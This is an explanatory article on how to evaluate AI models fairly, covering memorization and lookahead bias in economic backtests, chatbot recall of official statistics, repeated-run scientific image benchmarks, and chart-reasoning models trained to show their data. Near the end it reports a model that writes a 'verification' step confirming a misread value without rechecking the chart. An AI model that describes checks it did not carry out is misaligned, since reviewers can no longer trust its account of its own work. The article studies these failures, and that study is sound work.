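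Eliseev and Seleznev's test is one way to get more evidence. They ask for the same forecast twice, with the same statistics and the same instruction to ignore later events, and change only the stated dates. The first request uses the real dates, and the second moves the forecast to long after the model's release, where there are no outcomes to recall. A model that works only from the statistics should give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. A failure is a good reason to distrust the backtest, though it doesn't prove recall, since a model might forecast differently for a distant year for some other reason. Passing doesn't rule out recall either, as Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge.

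### Hiding the company's name

Another common remedy is to remove names, dates and numbers from the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed them from chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o still identified Apple every time, and usually the quarter as well. It named the right company for 66% of calls by large firms and 31% of calls by small ones. It recognized the furniture maker Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018 from a text that mentioned delayed shipments, a large foreign order and a change in tax law.

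A model can recognize a company without remembering what happened to it. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a month of masked headlines about one firm, it named the firm 21% of the time for headlines from before its training cutoff and 29% for those from after it (on only 133 cases). It can't have remembered the later headlines, so it must have identified the firm from the business they described. Recognizing the firm would compromise a forecast only if the model also remembered the outcome.

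Masking worked better on single headlines. When the masked headlines were about the largest firms, GPT-4o named the right firm 7.5% of the time. The paper compares this with 1.4% for random guessing, but always naming the firm with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

### The study of 150,000 financial statements

A 2024 University of Chicago study, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, seemed to show that a model could beat professional analysts without using memory. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 Turbo balance sheets and income statements covering 150,678 company-years from 1968 to 2021, and asked whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the next year. They removed the company names, replaced the years with labels such as *t* and *t* − 1, and put every statement into the same format.

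GPT-4 was right 60% of the time with a prompt that took it through an analyst's usual steps, and 52% of the time with a simple prompt. Analysts' forecasts from the month after each earnings announcement were right 53% of the time.

Kim and colleagues ran several checks for whether GPT-4 was recalling outcomes from its training data. They asked it to guess the company and the year from the statements, and it couldn't. They tested it on earnings for 2023, after its training data ended, and found similar accuracy in a smaller sample. They also reasoned that if GPT-4 were recalling outcomes, it should do unusually well in the financial crisis and the pandemic, when most companies' earnings fell, but it didn't.

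The researchers also trained a small neural network only on earlier years, and it too reached 60%. This supports their case, since it shows that a system with no knowledge of the outcomes can reach that score. But GPT-4 may have reached it in a different way, and it may have remembered something about a company even when it couldn't name it. The 2023 test is the best of the checks because it doesn't depend on getting the model to reveal what it remembers.

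Researchers have since been more critical of this kind of result. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which altering the financial statements reduced models' accuracy to chance, so its researchers suspected memorization. *Caution Ahead*, a paper from the same business school as Kim and colleagues, attributes much of AI's apparent superiority in accounting and finance to artifacts of the modeling process. The 60% should therefore be treated with caution, though the 2023 test is still evidence for it.

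### Forecasts made before the outcome

Researchers can avoid lookahead bias by testing a model on events that haven't happened yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour in the weeks before their official release. They did this for six months and gave more weight to the indicators that move stock prices most. GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg.

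Three tests showed no sign that the models had found that consensus online and copied it. When the researchers let a model keep estimating for five days after a release, its estimates jumped to the published figure, so the same test run a few days late would have measured how well the model looks things up.

Live tests are slow, since six months yields only a couple of GDP releases. Researchers can instead train models only on text from before a fixed date and backtest them on everything after it. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. In a test on stock returns, access to text from the forecast period gave a statistically significant advantage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) compared trading strategies based on models' interpretation of the news. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) was 0.95 with a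 model trained only on text from before the test period, about 54% of the 1.76 achieved with an ordinary model. The difference may come from the ordinary model's memory of what happened, or from its better interpretation of the news.

That last question is hard to settle because these models are small. DatedGPT's models have 1.3 billion parameters. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached 4 billion and came close to the ordinary models Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B in language comprehension, but both of those ordinary models are far weaker than the ones analysts use today.

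Models that can't know the outcome are also useful as a baseline. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter higher than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, but models that couldn't know most of the answers scored up to 0.64 because their answering habits happened to match the pattern of strong and weak periods. An ordinary model could therefore score 0.64 without remembering any outcomes.

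Six of the seven ordinary models beat the main memory-free baseline, so they probably remembered something. But when the researchers used the models to read Federal Reserve documents for a real-time GDP forecast, the benefit of memory was too small to detect. It was a few percent of the forecast error, and with only 50 quarters of data the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more. A model can remember outcomes when asked about them directly and still gain little from this in a particular forecast. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may gain more.

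### Asking for official statistics

Policymakers and journalists increasingly get official statistics from chatbots, according to the OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026). The chatbots' answers can omit the reference period or a footnote about revisions. The number may then be correct, but for a different quarter or an older edition of the data.

For the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *StatGPT* (2026), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request ten times in one conversation, 17% of the time in ten separate conversations, and 14% of the time when they supplied the publication and asked five times (quoted in Conversable Economist, *StatGPT the dangers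 of asking AI about statistics*, 2026).

These percentages presumably count individual growth rates, of which each table has 56, since 14% of five tables would be less than one table. The IMF revises its figures between issues, so a rate remembered from an older issue could be close and still count as wrong. This might explain the first two results, but it doesn't explain why supplying the publication didn't help. A user can't assume a model took its numbers from a file just because the file was provided.

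Tebrake and colleagues warn of "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In the IMF's own tool, also called StatGPT, the model writes a query and an official database supplies the number. This keeps figures the model remembers out of the answer, but the query can still select the wrong series.

### Revised figures and turning points

Statistical offices publish a first estimate and then revise it, sometimes several times. Training text contains all the versions, often unlabeled. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) examined the effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, by asking it for US figures going back to the 1940s.

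For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 points for unemployment but 1.07 points for GDP growth. It followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. GPT-4o's much smaller GDP error may come from the different model and prompt. The measure may also differ, since Crane and colleagues used annualized quarterly growth, which varies more than growth over a whole year.

Claude's GDP figures also mixed first estimates with revised figures. When the researchers asked for fully revised growth, the best-fitting mixture was 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, it was 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. If the first estimate was 2.0% and the revised figure 3.0%, these weights give about 2.6% for the first request and 2.3% for the second, neither of which matches a published figure.

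The researchers also found preliminary signs that Claude's recollection of growth in one quarter was skewed toward the figure for the next, even when they told it to ignore later data. This smoothing does little harm while the economy is steady, but neighboring quarters differ at a turning point, so it obscures the change that an official wants to date.

This could affect a decision. Suppose a government issues a warning once unemployment is 0.3 percentage points above its March level, and the value a model recalls is halfway between the first and revised figures.

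| Month | First published | Revised a year later | Remembered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.00% |
| April | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.05% |
| May | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.15% |
| June | 4.1% | 4.5% | 4.30% |
| July | 4.3% | 4.6% | 4.45% |

Unemployment crosses the warning threshold in July in the figures available at the time, in May in the revised figures, and in June in the model's remembered figures. In a backtest, the model would seem to have detected the downturn a month before the figures available at the time showed it, but only because it had remembered part of the revision. A historian who asked the model when unemployment crossed the threshold would get a date a month too late. Yet every remembered value is within 5% of both published versions, so all of them would count as correct under the usual tolerance.

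Crane and colleagues found this mixing in GDP but didn't test for it in unemployment, which Claude remembered much better. The example also assumes unusually large revisions. But even small errors can change the result of a rule that depends on a few tenths of a point.

A model may also be wrong about when a figure became public. Crane and colleagues asked Claude to imagine it was a given day in 2014 or early 2015 and name the latest available data for 13 indicators. On 20% of days, it usually cited unreleased data for at least one indicator.

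Economists deal with revisions by using vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on a given date. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses vintages going back to 1947 so that a method uses only data that policymakers could have seen. *MACROCAST* (2026) also treats the data published about six months after the period being forecast as the right answer. Someone asking an assistant about 2008 can do the same by supplying the vintage and saying whether they want the first estimate or the revised one.

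### The spot-check trap

An official checking whether an assistant can read a new inflation report might first try it on an old one. They ask about months they know, such as those in 2022, because they can easily check the answers. But the figures people know are usually those repeated in many articles, so the model can probably recall them too.

Suppose the official tests the assistant by asking whether inflation was above 3% in ten different months before the cutoff. GPT-4o answers such questions correctly about 98% of the time from memory alone, so if its errors are independent, it would get all ten right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A model that reads the report perfectly would also get all ten right, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that the assistant read the report. On months after the cutoff, where memory was right only 47% of the time, a model that didn't read the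 report would get all ten right about once in 1,900 tries. In terms of the earlier accuracy formula, the official has tested the assistant where *s* is close to 1 but will use it where *s* is much lower.

Slow-moving series are also a poor choice for checks because an assistant can pass without having read or remembered the right figure. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) collected 1,353 facts about economic indicators but counted only the 715 that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's value.

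A better check turns off web search and uses figures published after the model's release, which is a safer guide than the stated cutoff because that date can be wrong in either direction. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's errors on most series roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of the open model OLMo-2 and found that the Federal Reserve documents in it stopped in November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff.

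If there are too few new figures, the official can change some numbers in a copy of an old report and ask the assistant about those. This catches an assistant that answers from memory, but not one that reads the right cell and leaves out the footnote saying the figure is provisional. It also can't test a forecast, because nobody knows what would have followed the altered data. To test forecasts, the official has to record them and wait for the outcomes.

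## Scientific images: what repeated runs reveal

A model that guesses can be right once but will rarely be right three times in a row. For *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, gave each model 161 tasks on scientific images and ran every task three times. It counted a task as solved only if all three answers were right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved the most, 103 tasks (64%), two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

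The tasks come from a benchmark by the company Handshake AI, described in *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-one life science specialists wrote and reviewed questions about the images they work with, such as photographs of cells, maps of DNA and gels that separate proteins by size. At least one other expert answered each question independently, which took 16 minutes on average. The questions are not multiple choice. Counts must match the key exactly, and so must measurements unless the experts set an acceptable range. But only the final answer is graded.

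### Right once, right every time

In the original study, the models saw each image once and had no tools. For VIALS-AA, they could run code and inspect the image any number of times.

| | Tools | Right at least once in three runs | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original study | No | about 40% | under 17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | about 75% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | about 75% | 63% |

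Kimi and Astra perform about equally well when one success in three runs is enough, but Kimi failed to repeat its success on about 30% of all tasks, compared with about 12% for Astra.

The two best models in the original study were each right in 26.5% of single runs, but each got less than 17% of tasks right in all three runs. More than a third of their right answers (1 − 17/26.5 = 36%) therefore came from tasks that the same model got wrong in another run. Some of those answers were lucky, but others may have been careful readings of a detail that the model can barely make out, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

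Luck explains much less of the newer results. Suppose Astra had the same chance p of success on every task. To be right at least once on 75% of them, it would need

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.75,

which gives p = 0.37. It would then be right three times running on only 0.37³, or 5%, of tasks. It managed 63%, so there must be many tasks that it gets right nearly every time and others that it nearly always gets wrong.

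The table can't show how much the tools helped, because the models in it differ. But Lau and colleagues also ran the same models with and without tools. With tools, the average accuracy of Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to as much as 65.8%, and that of Kimi K3 from 20.9% to 64.2%. The weaker GLM-4.6V fell from 10.8% to 7.0%.

### Two routes to protein spot 22

Artificial Analysis published the steps that several models took on one task. The image shows a gel, in which an electric field has pulled proteins through a jelly. Smaller proteins travel further, so a protein's position indicates its weight, and a column of proteins with known weights provides the scale. The models had to identify the weight range of a faint spot marked with an arrow and a printed "22". The correct answer is 40–50 kDa (kilodaltons, a unit of molecular weight).

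GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times, looked again and answered 40–50 kDa. It measured nothing and drew no lines.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It enlarged the area around the spot, located the bands of the scale, and calculated the weight from the spot's position between them. On a gel, the logarithm of the weight falls roughly in a straight line with distance, so a point at height y between two bands at y₁ and y₂ has weight M, where

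log M = log M₁ + (y − y₁)/(y₂ − y₁) × (log M₂ − log M₁).

Claude did this for the label and the arrow as well as the spot, counting pixels from the top of the image:

| What the model measures | Pixel row | Calculated weight | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa | 50–70 kDa (wrong) |
| The tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa | 40–50 kDa (right) |
| The center of the spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa | 40–50 kDa (right) |

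Each pixel here covers about a third of a kilodalton, so the spot lies four pixels from the 50 kDa line. This gap is a seventh of the width of one of Claude's 28-pixel patches. In Claude's sixfold enlargement, it grows to 24 pixels, nearly the width of a whole patch. Enlarging the picture may make a small gap easier for the model to use, even though it adds no information.

A model that measured the arrow instead of the spot would also have answered 40–50 kDa, but only because the arrow's tip happens to lie about one pixel on the correct side of the line. That answer would be correct but ungrounded. A reviewer can rule out this error for Claude, whose record lists the spot separately, but not for Astra, whose record contains no measurement. Astra may well have judged the spot correctly, but a reviewer can't confirm that from its answer alone.

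More inspection doesn't guarantee a better reading. Grok 4.7 used 27 turns, viewed 20 images, drew grids and guide lines, and answered 50–70 kDa. In its last image, it circled the printed "22" and the tip of the arrow, and Artificial Analysis concludes that Grok probably took its range from these marks instead of the spot. Across all the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60% to Sol's 59%.

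### Reading an image file as numbers

Some models in VIALS-AA have no native vision, so they can't take in a picture directly. They can still work from the image file, because a digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model in another test that uses the same software can run code, but only models with vision get a tool for viewing images.

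For the gel, a model without vision could write a program that does the following:

1. Load the file as a grid of 412 × 409 pixels.
2. Run text-recognition software to find the printed weights and the "22", along with their positions.
3. Add up the darkness of each row in the column of known proteins. The darkest rows are the bands of the scale.
4. Search near the "22" for a group of pixels darker than the background.
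5. Calculate the weight from the position of that group.

The fourth step is the risky one. Printed ink is usually darker than a faint spot, so a simple program may find the arrow first. It would then calculate 49.7 kDa from the arrow instead of the spot, and the answer would still fall in the right range. The precision of that figure is not evidence that the program measured the right object.

A language model can also extract some information from the raw numbers without a program to process them. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, converted a picture of a playing card into a text file of about 45,000 color values and left out the picture's width and height. They asked GPT-6 Astra to read the file without using other tools. It correctly answered that the picture was probably the jack of spades, and added that it was more confident that the picture showed a card than it was about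 the rank and suit.

Astra has vision, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained only on text could do. The card was also a standard design from Wikipedia. A model that recognizes a white background, a border and a figure repeated upside down can fill in much of the rest from prior knowledge, which it couldn't do for a new gel.

### How much luck three runs remove

Over three independent blind guesses among four options, the chances are

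- at least one right: 1 − (3/4)³ = 58%,
- all three right: (1/4)³ = 1.6%.

On 161 four-option questions, a model that only guessed would get about 40 right in a single run. Over three runs, it would get about 93 right at least once, but only two or three right every time. Counting a question as solved after one success in three therefore rewards many lucky guesses, and requiring all three excludes nearly all of them.

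The 1.6% holds only if the model guesses afresh each time. Many models have favorite answers, like the "10:10" that some give for any clock. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer but picks the same favorite option 90% of the time. If the favorite is right on a quarter of the questions, the model is right three times running on

0.25 × 0.9³ = 18%

of them, which is more than eleven times the rate for fresh guesses.

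Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, matters for the same reason. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely next token, so three runs are nearly identical and their agreement means very little. Lau and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Artificial Analysis normally uses 0.6 for models that reason before answering and 0 for those that don't, unless the developer recommends something else.

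Users can repeat a run cheaply. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.06 per task in VIALS-AA, so three runs cost about $0.18. Asking the model how sure it is costs even less, but this was a poor substitute in the original study, where the models had no tools. No model there was right more than 30% of the time, even on answers it gave with high confidence.

### Easy questions with close variants

Models can also fail to repeat a right answer on easy images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, one original and three close variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's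 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small error rates add up quickly, so a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting four independent answers right in a row (0.97⁴).

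Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved perception far less than it improved work with text and symbols. These rates are probably worse than for easy questions in general, because the Google team kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

The variants make this a stricter test for memorized answers than VIALS-AA. A model that has memorized "four mugs" can answer correctly every time it is given the same picture, but it will fail when a variant has five. The charts redrawn with new data tested for memorization in the same way.

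### Mistakes that repeat

Repeating a question unchanged does not expose a right answer that comes from memory or from a misreading the model makes every time. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each about one image. In every run, it reads 60 images correctly, gets another 10 questions right from memory or a consistent misreading, and guesses at random on the other 30.

| | Single run | All three runs |
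|---|---|---|
| Right from reading the image | 60 | 60 |
| Right from memory or a consistent misreading | 10 | 10 |
| Right by guessing | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Ungrounded share of right answers | 23% | 15% |

Repetition removes nearly all the guesses and none of the other ten, so 15% of the answers that pass are still ungrounded.

Models in the original study were unlikely to have recalled the exact answers, because Lau and colleagues checked that the tasks weren't already online. But they published the benchmark in August, and are preparing hundreds of private tasks so that later models can't just adapt to the public ones. A model can also answer from general knowledge instead of measuring. One task shows a map of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and asks which features are at least 600 base pairs long. GLM-4.6V named one because features of that kind are "typically" that long, without measuring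 it on the map. The answer was wrong, but the same shortcut would have given the right answer in every run on a map where the feature had its usual length.

Different models can also share a misreading. In another task, the models had to rank eight samples by how much of a protein each contained, judging from the darkness of bands. Four of the ten models called samples 1 and 3 equal, although a measurement of the bands put sample 3 about 5% higher. Comparing any two of these four models would have shown perfect agreement. The usual 5% tolerance would not have caught the error either, since it accepts the same value for both samples.

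In the original study, 83–93% of errors across the models were misreadings of the image, such as miscounting cells or choosing the wrong band, rather than mistakes in calculation or scientific principle. An AI model classified these errors using the written reasoning and the answer key, without seeing the images, so the categories are approximate. It classified only wrong answers, so the number of right answers that rest on a misreading is unknown.

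### Copying numbers out of published figures

Researchers doing a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, often need numbers that a paper shows only in a figure. Someone then has to measure the points or bars against the axes, and a researcher with a few hundred figures may want a model to do it. VIALS involves similar measuring, but most of its tasks use working images from laboratories, and Lau and colleagues say that it doesn't assess published figures.

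In the extraction test by He and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash's values were off by about 7% on average on charts without printed numbers. Newer models with tools may do better, but figures in papers are often smaller and more crowded than charts drawn for a test.

A 7% error can be harmless or serious, depending on how the researcher uses the value. Suppose a treated group has a mean of 50 and an untreated group a mean of 45, so the treatment effect is 5. If the model reads both bars 7% too high, it gets 53.5 and 48.15, and the calculated effect is 5.35. If it reads only the treated group's bar 7% too high, the calculated effect is 8.5, which is 70% too large.

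Pooling studies reduces errors that fall randomly above or below the true value. If the effects from 20 equally weighted studies have independent errors of typically 7% each, their average is typically off by about 7/√20, or 1.6%. But if the model reads every effect 7% too high, the average is 7% too high however many studies are pooled. Averaging three runs of each extraction doesn't remove that bias either.

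The most damaging mistake may involve no wrong measurement at all. A meta-analysis usually gives each study the weight

w = 1/SE²,

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how precisely the study has estimated its result. The error bars in a figure may show the standard error or the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals differ. For a simple mean, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of individuals.

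Suppose a study of 25 mice has error bars of 2 units that show the standard error. Its weight should be 1/2² = 0.25. A model that mistakes the bars for the standard deviation divides by √25, gets a standard error of 0.4, and gives the study a weight of 6.25. The study now counts 25 times as much as it should, even though the model measured the mean and the length of the bars perfectly. If the model misreads the caption the same way each time, all three runs will agree.

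A research team can catch this by having the model quote the caption's definition of the error bars. It can check the measurements by asking for the pixel positions of the axis marks and each point, as in Claude's record of the gel, and verifying a sample by eye. To find out whether a model consistently reads high or low, the team needs figures whose true values it knows, ideally drawn from its own unpublished data.

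Repeated runs are still useful for deciding which figures a person should check first. If three runs on the gel give 48.7, 48.6 and 53.0 kDa, at least one must be wrong, and the third probably measured the label. If all three give 49.7, someone still has to check whether the model measured the spot or the arrow.

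## Chart models trained to show the data they read

A model's reading of a chart is easier to check when the model has written it down. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), Sinha, Frunza and colleagues from the University of Virginia and the bank Morgan Stanley trained small vision-language models to do this, using a method they call Chart-RVR. The model writes the type of chart, a table of its data, the steps of the calculation, and the answer. For the population chart, the model would write "bar", a table with Germany at 84 and Italy at 59, the subtraction, and 25.

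### A reward for each part

In training, the model answers each question four times and a program scores every response. Training then makes responses that score above the average of the four more likely. The total reward is the sum of these parts:

| Part | What earns the reward | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Matches the key, within 5% for numbers | 1 |
| Chart type | Matches the reference | 1 |
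| Table | Headings and cells match a reference table | 2 |
| Steps | Wording resembles a reference solution | 2 |
| Format | All the parts are there and a program can read them | 1 |
| Length | The reasoning has 150 to 400 tokens | 1 |

The table score is

correct headings / headings in the reference + average share of correct cells per row.

A table that a program can read earns a bonus of 0.5 even if its contents are wrong.

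For the steps, a program compares sentences by their vectors, as in the CRYSTAL benchmark, and the similarity of sentences a and b is

s(a, b) = ½ (1 + cos(a, b)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The reward is the average similarity of the first three steps to the first three reference steps, plus the similarity of everything after them to the rest of the reference.

Suppose the reference table for the population chart has the headings "Country" and "Population", and the model writes the same headings but puts Germany at 80 and Italy at 55. The two correct headings earn 2/2 = 1. Each row has a correct name and a wrong number, so the cells earn (1/2 + 1/2)/2 = 0.5. The table scores 1.5 out of 2 even though every number is wrong. Cells have to match exactly, so 83 million for Germany would earn no more credit than 8 million would.

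The score still changes what the model learns. Suppose two of the four responses have the right table, the other two have 80 and 55 in theirs, and all four answer 25. If only the answer counts, all four get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the correct readings. This happened in the MeasureBench training described earlier. With the table reward, and everything else equal, the two responses with correct tables score 0.25 above the average and the other two score 0.25 below it.

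The reference tables, though, came from a larger model, Qwen2.5VL-72B, not from measurements of the charts. It had the correct answers when it wrote the tables and the reference steps, so it could misread two bars and still produce a solution that ends in the right number. A program then discarded solutions whose last step didn't contain the right answer, but that filter can't catch such misreadings. Three researchers also checked 1,000 of the solutions, and each rejected fewer than six. In a separate check on 200 charts, a person and the larger model agreed almost perfectly, and only slightly less well on the 48 charts where they had to estimate values from the axis. The references are therefore probably good, but where the larger model misread a bar, training rewarded the small model for repeating the mistake.

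### Accuracy against answer-only training

The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its training questions came from ChartQA, PlotQA and ChartFC, so the other three benchmarks are a better test of how it handles unfamiliar charts.

| Benchmark | Untrained, gives only an answer | Answer reward | Imitation, then answer reward | Answer, type and table rewards | Chart-RVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
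| ChartQA | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| PlotQA | 80.5% | 56.2% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ChartFC | 74.4% | 58.6% | 77.5% | 63.9% | 77.6% |
| EvoChart | 48.7% | 38.9% | 45.1% | 51.7% | 53.4% |
| ChartQAPro | 25.7% | 17.6% | 24.9% | 27.7% | 28.4% |
| ChartBench | 66.0% | 48.1% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 68.3% |

Chart-RVR also received the format and length rewards, as did the two versions trained without imitation ("Answer reward" and "Answer, type and table rewards"). The model in the "imitation" column first learned to reproduce the worked solutions and then trained on a reward for the answer. It is the fairest comparison for Chart-RVR, which beats it by about 1 point or less on the three familiar benchmarks and by 2 to 8 points on the others.

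Sinha and colleagues write that Chart-RVR outperforms the untrained model on all six benchmarks, but in their results it is 1.8 points behind on PlotQA. This is still a good result, because small models normally lose a lot of accuracy when they show their work. When the researchers asked the untrained model for the same table and steps, its score fell from 82.0% to 73.1% on ChartQA and from 48.7% to 29.6% on EvoChart. Much larger models may not lose accuracy this way, but the study didn't test any.

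### How checkable the output is

The study scores table errors from 0 to 2 by adding the share of missing headings to the share of wrong cells. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of numbers in the first three steps that aren't within 5% of any value in the reference table.

| Benchmark | Table error, untrained | Table error, imitation | Table error, Chart-RVR | Unsupported numbers, untrained | Unsupported numbers, Chart-RVR |
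|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 15% | 10% |
| PlotQA | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 12% | 8% |
| ChartFC | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 18% | 13% |
| EvoChart | 0.99 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 31% | 18% |
| ChartQAPro | 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 46% | 34% |

The model trained to reconstruct tables produced worse tables than the untrained model on four of the five benchmarks. The paper doesn't discuss this result and emphasizes the improvement over imitation on EvoChart, from 1.28 to 1.22. Exact matching may partly explain the worse scores, since it counts a differently worded heading or a bar read as 83 instead of 84 as a complete miss. Either way, a reviewer can't assume that a table is right because the model was trained to write tables.

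The fall in unsupported numbers is more encouraging, although the measure is lenient. A number counts as supported if it is within 5% of any value in the table. On the population chart, 80 million counts because it is close to Germany's 84 million, and 84 million would count even if it were given as Italy's population.

Two AI judges, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Next-72B, also gave the reasoning two ratings from 1 to 5, one for whether it consists of separate steps that a reader could check and one for whether each step refers to an identifiable part of the chart. GPT-4o's average rating for checkable steps was 2.41 for the untrained model, 3.12 after imitation and 4.36 for Chart-RVR. It was instructed not to consider whether the answer was correct. A response that misreads both values and says "Germany is 80, Italy is 55, and 80 − 55 = 25" deserves full marks for checkable steps, because a reader can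 still check each one.

The last measure is how much the reasoning increases a larger model's confidence in the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer | chart, reasoning) − log P(correct answer | chart).

On EvoChart, the untrained model's reasoning lowered this by 9.13, while Chart-RVR's raised it by only 0.02. Chart-RVR's reasoning raised it by 3.66 on PlotQA but lowered it by 4.3 on ChartQA, a larger drop than the 2.22 after imitation. A wrong table that leads to the right answer could also produce a gain, so the measure is a better test of whether the reasoning supports the answer than of whether the reasoning is true.

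### Checking one answer

With this kind of output, a reviewer can compare the table with the chart, calculate the answer from the table, and compare the result with the model's answer. The second step takes a single spreadsheet formula. Here are three invented responses to the question of how many more people live in Germany than in Italy:

| Chart (millions) | Model's table | Model's steps | Model's answer | Recomputed from the table |
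|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 and 59 | 80 and 55 | 80 − 55 | 25 | 25 |
| 84 and 59 | 84 and 59 | 83 − 58 | 25 | 25 |
| 70 and 59 | 70 and 59 | "Germany has 25 million more" | 25 | 11 |

The first response reaches the right answer from a wrong table. Recomputing the answer from the table doesn't expose the error, because the wrong values still lead to the stated answer. The reviewer has to compare the table with the bars in the chart.

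The table in the second response is correct, but the model apparently didn't use it, since the steps contain two other numbers, perhaps recalled from a different year. The answer is still right and matches the table, so a reader can find the problem only by comparing the steps with the table.

The third comes from a chart with Germany's bar lowered to 70 million. The model copied the new height into its table but then gave the old answer. Recomputing the answer from the table reveals the mismatch. On the original chart, the same behavior would have produced a correct table and a correct answer. If the model had also written "84 − 59" there, nothing in its output would have shown that the answer came from memory.

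The question determines how much of the table a reviewer needs to check. Finding the difference between two countries requires two cells, but finding the largest of 20 countries requires all 20. Subtraction also calls for a stricter tolerance. If both bars only have to be within 5%, Germany can be anywhere from 79.8 to 88.2 million and Italy from 56.05 to 61.95 million, so the difference can be anywhere from 17.85 to 32.15 million. Both cells could pass while the answer was off by almost 29%.

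A model's own verification steps can fail to catch a misreading. In one of the paper's examples, the model trained by imitation reads 14% from a line chart where the correct value is 21%, then adds steps that confirm the 14% without returning to the chart. The prompt that produced its training examples asked for a final step to verify the answer, so the model may have learned to write such a step without doing the check it describes.

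### Marking the place on the chart

A table doesn't show which bar a number came from. In 2025, researchers tried to show this by adding boxes to tens of thousands of ChartQA questions, with each box around a bar, point or label that the answer depends on. They then trained five models to give the corners of the boxes along with the answer.

TinyChart, a model with 3 billion parameters, was the best at drawing boxes on the human-written questions. It answered 76.4% of these correctly but got every box right on only 49.4%. It therefore gave a correct answer with a wrong or missing box on at least 27% of the questions, or at least 35% of those it answered correctly. Some of the boxes counted as wrong may still be reasonable. For a question about the largest category in a stacked bar chart, one annotator might mark the legend and another the bar. But the figure is high enough that neither a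 correct answer nor a correct box is reliable evidence that the other is correct.

Learning to draw boxes also seemed to make TinyChart more accurate, since it had scored only 59.0% before the extra training. The training included practice on tens of thousands of chart questions, which may explain part of the gain. Another chart model, ChartGemma, dropped from 82.5% to 71.2%.

Boxes and tables catch different mistakes. A reviewer can quickly see from the boxes if a model has subtracted the bars of two other countries that also happen to differ by 25 million. If the model marks the right bars but misreads them as 80 and 55, the error shows up only in the table. With both, the reviewer can go from each cell to its bar without searching for it.

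### Checking statements with code

A written description of a chart gives the reader dozens of claims to check instead of one answer. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, compared four ways of automating this checking, using 16 descriptions with 938 points that two of the researchers had checked by hand. In the first two, an AI judge looked at the chart and assessed either the whole description or a list of separate claims taken from it. In the other two, a model extracted a data table from the chart, and then a model wrote code to test the description or the claims against that table.

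The judge that saw the whole description did best, with an F1 score of 0.91. It found 88% of the errors, compared with 73% for code that tested separate claims.

Wang and colleagues traced the mistakes to five causes:

- The check overlooked an error in the description.
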